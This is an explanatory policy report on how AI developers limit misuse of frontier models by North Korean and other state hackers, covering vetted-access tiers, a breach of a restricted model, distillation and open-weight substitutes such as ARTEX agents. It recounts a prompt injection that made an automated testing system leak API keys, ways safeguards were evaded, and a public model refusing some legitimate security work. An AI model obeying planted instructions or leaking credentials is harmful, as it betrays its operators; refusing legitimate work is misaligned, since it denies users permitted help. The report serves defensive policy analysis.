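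Developers could make these interruptions longer by targeting what the services need in bulk, such as payment cards, email addresses and network connections. That requires help from banks and internet companies, which can see parts of a network that AI developers can't. AI developers also need to share information with each other, because the same accounts and connections may carry traffic to several of them.

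In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese AI companies of "systematic" distillation of American models, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Those companies are the largest users of the proxy networks, so pressure on them might shrink the market. But ordinary programmers in China would still want Claude and ChatGPT, and their demand alone could keep enough services in business for a few thousand North Koreans to use.

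## Limiting the strongest models to vetted customers

A developer can limit the capabilities it considers most dangerous to customers it has approved in advance, even if it cannot keep every North Korean off its ordinary models. Under such a vetted-access programme, everyone else gets a model with stronger safeguards.

### The same model with different safeguards

Anthropic still offers one underlying model in two forms, the public Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. When the first Fable model came out in June 2026, Anthropic sent some cybersecurity and biology questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

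Public models are not far behind restricted ones in raw ability. The restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6 percent on a test of rediscovering known software flaws. The public Opus 5.5 scored 81.3 percent with its safeguards switched off, which was better than the previous restricted model, Mythos 5.1. Much of an approved customer's advantage therefore comes from working without the safeguards.

Developers check people as well as requests because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. A security tester who wants to prove that a flaw is real may have to write code that exploits it. Similarly, in biology, Anthropic's filters let through most of the toxin research described earlier because it could have led to medicines. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

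Anthropic began restricting access with Project Glasswing in April 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June and opened a broader three-tier programme in October.

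OpenAI began a similar programme, which it now calls Daybreak, with an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* described the programme as "an identity and trust-based framework".

### What the programmes check and record

The table gives the main rules as of late 2026, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's guidance on Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | Who can use it once approved |
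|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business verification, a description of the security work | No default limit for organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Also proof of an established testing team or firm, and a statement that the organisation runs background checks | Up to 75 people |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | Also authority to test those systems, in a review with the US government | Up to 25 people |
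| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Identity verification and a hardware security key for individuals, a review for organisations | Users or projects that an administrator selects |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | A review of the organisation and its planned work | Users or projects that an administrator selects |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations with Daybreak Red | Separate approval, connections only from approved network addresses | Users or projects that an administrator selects |

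Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access, includes Mythos 5.2, with safeguards relaxed for defensive work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. OpenAI's lowest tier, Daybreak Blue, keeps the standard safeguards on the company's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and relaxes them only on certain other models. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which leaves little time to investigate a plausible front company.

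By default, Anthropic keeps the requests and answers for 30 days and has people review what its software flags. Some customers already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work. OpenAI does not grant zero data retention automatically, and GPT-6 Cyber customers that have it must set up a separate safety process. Any exemption makes a later investigation harder, as happened with the virologists' platform.

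Both companies restrict sharing. OpenAI forbids approved customers from reselling Daybreak or building it into a product for outsiders. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a customer wants to offer.

### Misuse by model class

The misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case of distillation involving Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

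The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies planted malicious instructions in one company's automated testing system, which caused it to reveal the company's API keys for several developers' models. The criminal also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and none worked. A stolen key normally gives access only to the models its owner may use, so keys from companies without access to the unreleased model would not have helped, though a key from an approved customer might have.

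The Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills for its next model because Anthropic's safeguards made Fable's answers less useful. Zhipu's employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. They used the other developer's model to solve hacking exercises and Opus mainly to grade the solutions. Fable's safeguards worked, but Zhipu could still get much of what it wanted from one of Anthropic's competitors.

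Neither failure directly tests a vetted-access programme. Fable is open to the public, so Zhipu's difficulty is evidence that content filters can work, but it doesn't show whether customer checks do. The criminal was after an unreleased model, which a developer can protect more easily than one that thousands of approved people use every day.

### Other explanations for the clean record

Fable had little time to attract misuse. It came out in June, and the US government's order soon took it offline for more than two weeks, so by the end of August it had been available for about 65 days of a roughly 270-day period. Detection can also be slow. The Chinese hackers who attacked Vietnamese targets used Claude over nine months, so a similar campaign that began on Fable in July might not have been detected by September.

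Mythos had been around longer but had very few users. Suppose one in 1,000 Claude users had access to it and they were as likely as anyone else to misuse it. A random sample of 100 misuse cases would then have about a 90 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of including none on Mythos. Finding no cases would therefore be likely even if the vetting did nothing except keep the programme small.

Keeping the programme small is useful in itself, though, because it leaves fewer accounts to steal or borrow and lets investigators watch each one more closely. But the record cannot show how well Anthropic would identify dishonest applicants.

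Anthropic also reports on itself. In July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot AI had distilled Fable to develop its K3 model, according to Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026). In September, Anthropic wrote that most of the customer requests Moonshot relayed in one ten-day period went to Opus. Anthropic reported one distillation case involving Fable but did not say which company was behind it. It could be Moonshot or Zhipu. If both companies got usable answers from Fable, Anthropic's count of one case is too low.

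Outsiders have few ways to settle such questions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, with only 34 percent, and mechanisms for independent oversight were largely absent. The study judged written commitments rather than practice, so it gives no reason to think that Anthropic's count is wrong, but it suggests that few people outside a company's management can check such a count.

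The way Anthropic chose its cases slightly supports its claim. It published the misuse it considered most notable, and an attack carried out with Mythos would certainly have qualified. But such an attack would also have been the most embarrassing case to publish.

### The Mythos Preview breach

Unauthorised users got into Anthropic's restricted programme on the day it was announced. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat had gained access to Mythos Preview. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group worked out where the model was by combining that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company.

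The group was still using the model when Bloomberg reported the breach about two weeks later. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity extended beyond the contractor's systems.

This breach does not contradict Anthropic's statement that none of its published misuse cases involved Mythos, because unauthorised access is not necessarily misuse, but the access control still failed. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes from outside without success, while a group with one member inside the supply chain got in almost at once.

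David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 or so approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Lindner also asserted that China must already have breached the model. That is a guess, since the group had an insider's credentials, which another intruder might lack. But other groups may have got in without telling a journalist.

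Anthropic's current rules would make shared or stolen credentials harder to use. Its upper tiers require devices the customer controls, logins that resist phishing, and accounts on the customer's own domain. They no longer allow ordinary API keys. But these rules apply only to customers, and the April breach came through one of Anthropic's suppliers.

### What North Korea's hiring record implies

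A North Korean who gets a job at an approved company doesn't need to steal credentials. The employer supplies the account, the device and the login method, and a connection through its network comes from an approved address. Checks on these things are good at stopping outsiders, but the worker passes them like any other employee.

Red Team Access also requires background checks, but the customer runs them and attests to Anthropic that it does. KnowBe4's background check on the North Korean it hired came back clear. Anthropic's published requirements call for identity documents from the person who submits an application, but not from the other members of the team.

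The lowest tier has a more obvious weakness. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user, so a North Korean hired to build a company's website would get the same access as its security staff without asking for it. Companies on the Enterprise plan can limit access to particular roles, and Anthropic advises them to do so.

A programme that vets organisations can also approve only honest ones and still admit a dishonest person, and this risk grows with the number of people given access. Suppose 200 approved organisations each give access to 25 people, and one in 10,000 such people is secretly a North Korean worker. The chance that at least one of the 5,000 people with access is a North Korean worker would be about 39 percent (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). If stricter hiring cut the rate to one in 100,000, the chance would fall to about 5 percent. These rates are invented to illustrate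 the risk.

The risk is probably lower in the upper tiers than in an ordinary programming job. Customers can give Red Team and Specialized Access only to members of the team named in the application, and people on such teams tend to know each other's work. Most of the IT workers' activity that Anthropic found in 2025 was website development, which would not prepare them well for a job testing power grids. A worker who used an employer's account for hacking would also leave a record under the name on the payroll and could lose the salary.

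No published case shows a North Korean using Mythos or one of OpenAI's restricted models. But the group behind a large cryptocurrency theft would need only one person with access, who could pass on the results without being a hacker. That person would not have to be a North Korean hire, since the Contagious Interview hackers already try to break into programmers' computers, and some programmers will have access to the restricted models.

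Employers could reduce this risk by meeting each person face to face, checking their original documents and making new staff wait several months before they get access. A hired stand-in can attend one meeting, but would find it much harder to keep up the pretence in an office for months. For a team of 25, these steps take a modest amount of work. Developers could require them for the upper tiers and audit a sample of customers instead of accepting their word.

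A developer can also let customers use a model without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model themselves. The company therefore lets some customers use Mythos through products that return only a specific result, such as a suggested patch. One of these, Claude Security, scans a customer's code and lists the flaws it finds. A dishonest employee of the customer could not use it to write an attack, but a list of unfixed flaws would still be valuable to a hacker.

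### The cost to small firms, researchers and poorer countries

Strict vetting favours established organisations. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with any one of several proofs, such as a recognised accreditation, full membership of an international association of security teams, or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and document recent work for a client. An honest firm that opened six months ago would fail the age requirement. The North Korean front companies that MSMT found in the United States are old enough to meet it, though they should find it harder to produce the certificates and client records. Anthropic aims to finish these reviews within two weeks, but high demand has slowed them.

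Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview before the company had a formal application process. Large companies are usually better at lobbying. The safeguards also affect defenders who keep using the public model. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's Dianne Penn acknowledged that it might refuse some legitimate security work.

Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest tiers. For Daybreak Blue they need proof of identity, a paid plan and a physical security key, and OpenAI does not offer the programme in every region. After a technical error in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from some approved individuals and told them to apply again. One wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that they had been approved for more than a month but were declared ineligible after reapplying. OpenAI's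 support staff cannot override such a decision or explain the checks behind it. This prevents impostors from persuading support staff to grant them access, but it also leaves honest researchers with no useful appeal.

Access has also gone mainly to rich countries. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* lists 15 countries that the Financial Times linked to the June expansion. All but India are rich, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. When the US government relaxed its order on Mythos 5 later that month, Anthropic restored access first to a set of American organisations.

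People without access still benefit when approved organisations fix widely used software. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and those fixes protect all Firefox users. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. But neither effort helps a bank or a small cryptocurrency exchange find flaws in its own code, and exchanges are among North Korea's favourite targets.

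Products that scan a customer's own code are a better way to help these defenders than looser vetting, because the provider can offer them with much less trust in the user. Claude Security is limited to Enterprise customers, so many small exchanges can't use it yet. Offering a similar product at a price they can afford would protect likely victims without giving more people direct control of the model.

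## Open-weight models as a substitute

A developer can vet or ban customers only while it or a partner runs the model. Once the developer publishes the model's files, a North Korean can run a copy without an account that the developer could close or requests that it could log. If the model refuses to write malicious code, someone with the files can retrain it until it complies. The developer also can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

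These advantages go only to people who run the model themselves. Many users of open-weight models pay a company such as DeepSeek to run it for them, and that company can see their requests and ban them. An American company that hosts an open-weight model has the same duty as OpenAI to refuse North Koreans. Chinese hosts have not always kept them out, since TraderTraitor had obtained DeepSeek accounts by 2025.

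### What it takes to run one

A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers its developer adjusts during training. The memory it needs is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one, which is about half a byte in a heavily compressed model.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from August 2025, has about 21 billion parameters. At roughly half a byte per parameter, it takes up a little over 10 gigabytes and can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Kimi K2, a large model that Moonshot AI released the same summer, has a trillion parameters and would take up about 500 gigabytes at the same compression. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K2 would need at least seven of them, and in practice a server with eight. The same calculation gives a rough figure for newer models.

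Running the small model takes little more skill than installing any other program. Running the large one takes someone who can split it across several chips and keep a server working, which is ordinary work for a systems engineer. North Korea has plenty of people who could learn to do this, so getting the hardware is probably harder.

### Kimsuky's experiments

Kimsuky, one of the Reconnaissance General Bureau's hacking groups, has started running models on its own machines. The South Korean security company Genians spent months studying logs from servers that the group used to control infected computers, and published its findings in August 2026. The hackers had also used these servers to develop malware and try out AI software.

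Genians found traces of three programs for running language models locally. One had left behind a security key that it creates when first started, so the hackers had run it, not just downloaded it.

The hackers had set up another of the programs for retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program searches the user's own files for passages relevant to a question and the model bases its answer on them. A spy could use this to find the valuable documents in a large stolen archive without showing any of them to an outside company. Genians thinks this use is likely but does not report which documents the hackers loaded.

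The group had also collected a speech recognition model that OpenAI gives away, along with a Korean-language guide to using it. The model could turn stolen recordings of calls and meetings into searchable text. Other files were components for building AI agents into the group's own programs. Some run a model locally on graphics chips, while others connect to commercial services from OpenAI and Microsoft, so the group does not seem to have planned to use only local models.

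Genians found no training data or retrained models, and concluded that the hackers were still learning how to use models built by others. Genians does not name the models the hackers ran or describe an attack in which a local model helped. AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026) adds that nobody could independently verify the findings. The findings are consistent with Microsoft's assessment two months later, which placed Kimsuky below the other seven North Korean groups it ranked.

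The same hackers were still using ChatGPT. One typed a question in Korean about turning off a reporting feature in Microsoft's security software, translated it into English with Google Translate, and pasted the result into ChatGPT. OpenAI blocks North Korea, so the hacker had to get around the block or use access that someone else had arranged. But a small local model could probably have answered the question, and the hacker may just have found ChatGPT more convenient.

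### ARTEX and the models behind it

An open-source agent can make a modest model much more useful to a hacker. ARTEX, which a Chinese developer published in July 2026, is meant for security testers who have permission to attack a system. The user gives it a target and a goal. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), one agent then divides the goal into tasks, others carry them out with existing hacking tools, and all record their findings in a shared map of the target.

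Microsoft has seen two North Korean groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, using ARTEX since late October 2026. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published a month later, also names both groups, along with several Chinese ones. In March, according to Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), unreliability and operational risk were still keeping hackers from using agents widely.

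The developer took the code down in October, after attackers had used it against South Korean banks, but by then others had copied it. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several people who were still giving copies away, and a Chinese security company now sells its own version. A developer who regretted publishing a model's weights would likewise be unable to withdraw the existing copies.

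ARTEX contains no language model, so its user must supply one. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that ARTEX works with any model. The table shows what investigators know about the models used in two Chinese campaigns and in the North Korean groups' activity.

| User of ARTEX | Models | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-speaking criminal who attacked South Korean financial companies | Mainly DeepSeek v4.1-flash, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for related work | Not stated |
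| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | Mainly DeepSeek, with a second commercial model | The second model came through a subscription; not stated for DeepSeek |
| Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet | Not named | Unknown |

The details of the first campaign come from *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). Coker also writes that the criminal asked Claude for help finding buyers for the stolen data. Coker may have confused Claude with Claude Code, the Anthropic program that the criminal used with other companies' models.

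CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports which models Vapor Panda chose, and KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) summarises the rest of CrowdStrike's findings. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and CrowdStrike confirmed that it had broken into nine and was active inside them. A human operator still intervened at important moments, for example to steer the agents towards computers without CrowdStrike's software.

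In a single intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A local server would need 16 days to read that many at 1,000 tokens a second, or 39 hours at 10,000. Good software can save some of this work, because agents reread much of the same text. But a group that wanted to attack hundreds of targets at once would still need many servers, or a company to run the model for it.

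Only some hacking agents let users switch from a commercial service to a local model. The agent described in Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026) works through Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, so an account ban would stop it until the user found another account. The agent in Help Net Security's *PentAGI* accepts either a commercial service or a local model, so its user could switch after a ban by changing a setting.

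### North Korea's own research and chips

North Korea has its own AI researchers. In January 2024, 38 North described published work by North Korean scientists on machine learning for wargames, surveillance and nuclear reactor safety, some of it with colleagues abroad. Models for such tasks are usually far smaller and narrower than a chatbot. The work shows that these scientists understand the field, but not that they could build a rival to Claude or DeepSeek.

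They would also struggle to get the chips. The UN's 2017 ban on selling industrial machinery to North Korea covers customs categories that include computers and chips, and US export controls separately bar sales of advanced AI hardware. No reliable public count exists of how many such chips the country has obtained despite these restrictions.

Chip controls hinder training a model much more than running one. A company needs thousands of chips for weeks or months to train a leading model, but a small team can run the finished model on one server. North Korea has stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency and can easily afford a server. Smuggling one in should be far easier than smuggling in a data centre, and a North Korean team in China or Russia could use a server there.

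### What denial is worth

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and the size of that gap limits how much access controls can achieve. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI used an index combining many tests to estimate that the gap averaged about three months. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and found the widest differences in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model it tested solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

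Both estimates are more than a year old and predate every model in the table above, so they are only a rough guide to today's gap. Chinese developers have trained models on Claude's answers, which may have narrowed the gap since. Both estimates also compare open-weight models with closed models that were available to the public. The gap with a restricted model such as Claude Mythos is probably larger, at least for hacking.

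If open-weight models catch up with a closed model's abilities after three months, even a perfect access control would keep those abilities from North Korea for only three months, plus the time it takes to get the new model running. The delay recurs with each new generation, so North Korea would always be about three months behind. Defenders could use that time to find and fix flaws, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing.

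However, if the North Koreans can evade the control before open-weight models catch up, it delays them only until they do. An IT worker who can replace a banned account in three days loses three days, whether open-weight models are three months or three years behind. For public models, evasion will usually end the delay long before open-weight models do. How far open-weight models lag matters most for vetted-access programmes, because a hacker cannot get into one with a stranger's passport.

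### Who needs the best models

A North Korean IT worker who builds websites and writes to colleagues in English can do most of that work with an open-weight model. Even if the workers Anthropic banned in 2025 depended on Claude, open-weight models would have matched the Claude of August 2025 before the end of that year, assuming the average lag behind closed models that Epoch AI estimates. A worker in Shenyang does not need to run a model, since DeepSeek offers its service to anyone in China.

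Hackers need more capable models, though often less capable than one might expect, and none of the attacks described here required the most capable model in the world. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, notes that the attackers in the South Korean bank breaches exploited a kind of mistake that security testers have been reporting for 20 years. Vapor Panda entered a Greek government network partly with keys that were in a 2022 file and that nobody had replaced. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with little expertise run complicated attacks, some of which reached privileged access in under three hours.

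Finding new flaws in well-defended software is different. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at this task. A North Korean group planning to rob a large cryptocurrency exchange through an unknown flaw would have good reason to want a model of that class.

An attack in September 2026 complicates this distinction. An AI agent broke into a Dutch institute that handles reports of software flaws, using two previously unknown flaws. KIberblick notes that the news site BleepingComputer has linked the attack to ARTEX. If a mid-range model found those flaws, open-weight models are closer to the frontier in hacking than the older tests suggest. But the attacker may have already known about the flaws and given them to the agent.

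A weapons institute has to consider secrecy as well as a model's capability, and only a model running on its own computers can guarantee secrecy. One server might be enough for a small department. No AI developer would then have any chance of noticing the scientists' work.

An open-weight model needs no internet connection, so the government could even retrain one to give approved answers and put it on the domestic network for ordinary North Koreans. A country block would not prevent that either.

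### Whether substitutes make the controls pointless

Vehent argues that account bans stop working once attackers run open-weight models on their own machines. The successes that OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have reported depended, in his words, on "a control that only exists while the attacker chooses to be a customer". He advises companies to rely instead on their own defenses, such as limiting what each account and program can reach.

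The reasoning is sound, but the ARTEX campaigns support it less strongly than Vehent suggests. He assumes the attackers ran DeepSeek themselves, which the published findings do not establish. CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda paid for a subscription to its second model. Grok is also an American commercial product. If these attackers were customers of AI companies, the companies could have banned them, although DeepSeek might have had little interest in doing so.

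Hackers' choice of models can be cited in support of the view that access controls still matter. CrowdStrike examined four hacking groups that attacked targets between May and August 2026 and found that they relied largely on versions of Claude, with some use of DeepSeek, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026). None of the four was identified as North Korean. CrowdStrike could study them because they had left their AI systems open to anyone on the internet, so more careful groups may behave differently. Kimsuky's continued use of ChatGPT is more direct evidence about North Korea.

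North Koreans' repeated return to commercial services that ban them shows that they prefer these services to local models, but not by how much, because returning takes them little effort. Someone who already has many other people's identities might go back to ChatGPT for a slightly better answer, or to avoid maintaining a server. The virologists' covert platform is better evidence of a real difference between commercial and local models, because its operator already had other models available and still rebuilt access to Claude after a ban.

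A group that moved to local models would also lose some scale, judging by Vapor Panda's 1.4 billion tokens. Having to buy and run their own servers would limit how many targets hackers could attack at once, even if each attack were just as good. But a ban has this effect only if Chinese hosts refuse them too. Otherwise a banned hacker can move to DeepSeek's service and keep the scale and most of the quality.

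On this evidence, bans on ordinary accounts no longer deprive IT workers of much, and they do little against hackers who use old techniques. They are now useful mainly for the evidence that developers collect before imposing them. Restricting the strongest models is still worthwhile, because an equivalent model isn't available to download for some months, and finding a new flaw in an exchange's software during that time could be worth more than a year of IT workers' wages.

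Some of that evidence would remain if attackers moved to local models. Genians and CrowdStrike got their findings from logs, settings and notes on attackers' own servers. Markovic (2026), in *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework*, reports Microsoft's finding that ARTEX uses familiar techniques and that its tools sometimes send recognisable traffic. A victim's security staff can therefore spot an attack without knowing which model is behind it. But they would see it only after it had begun, while an AI developer can sometimes see the preparations.

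Microsoft could help settle the argument by finding out which models Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet use with ARTEX. If they run DeepSeek on their own servers, Vehent is right about them and no AI company can cut them off, but if they pay for a hosted model, the company hosting it still can.
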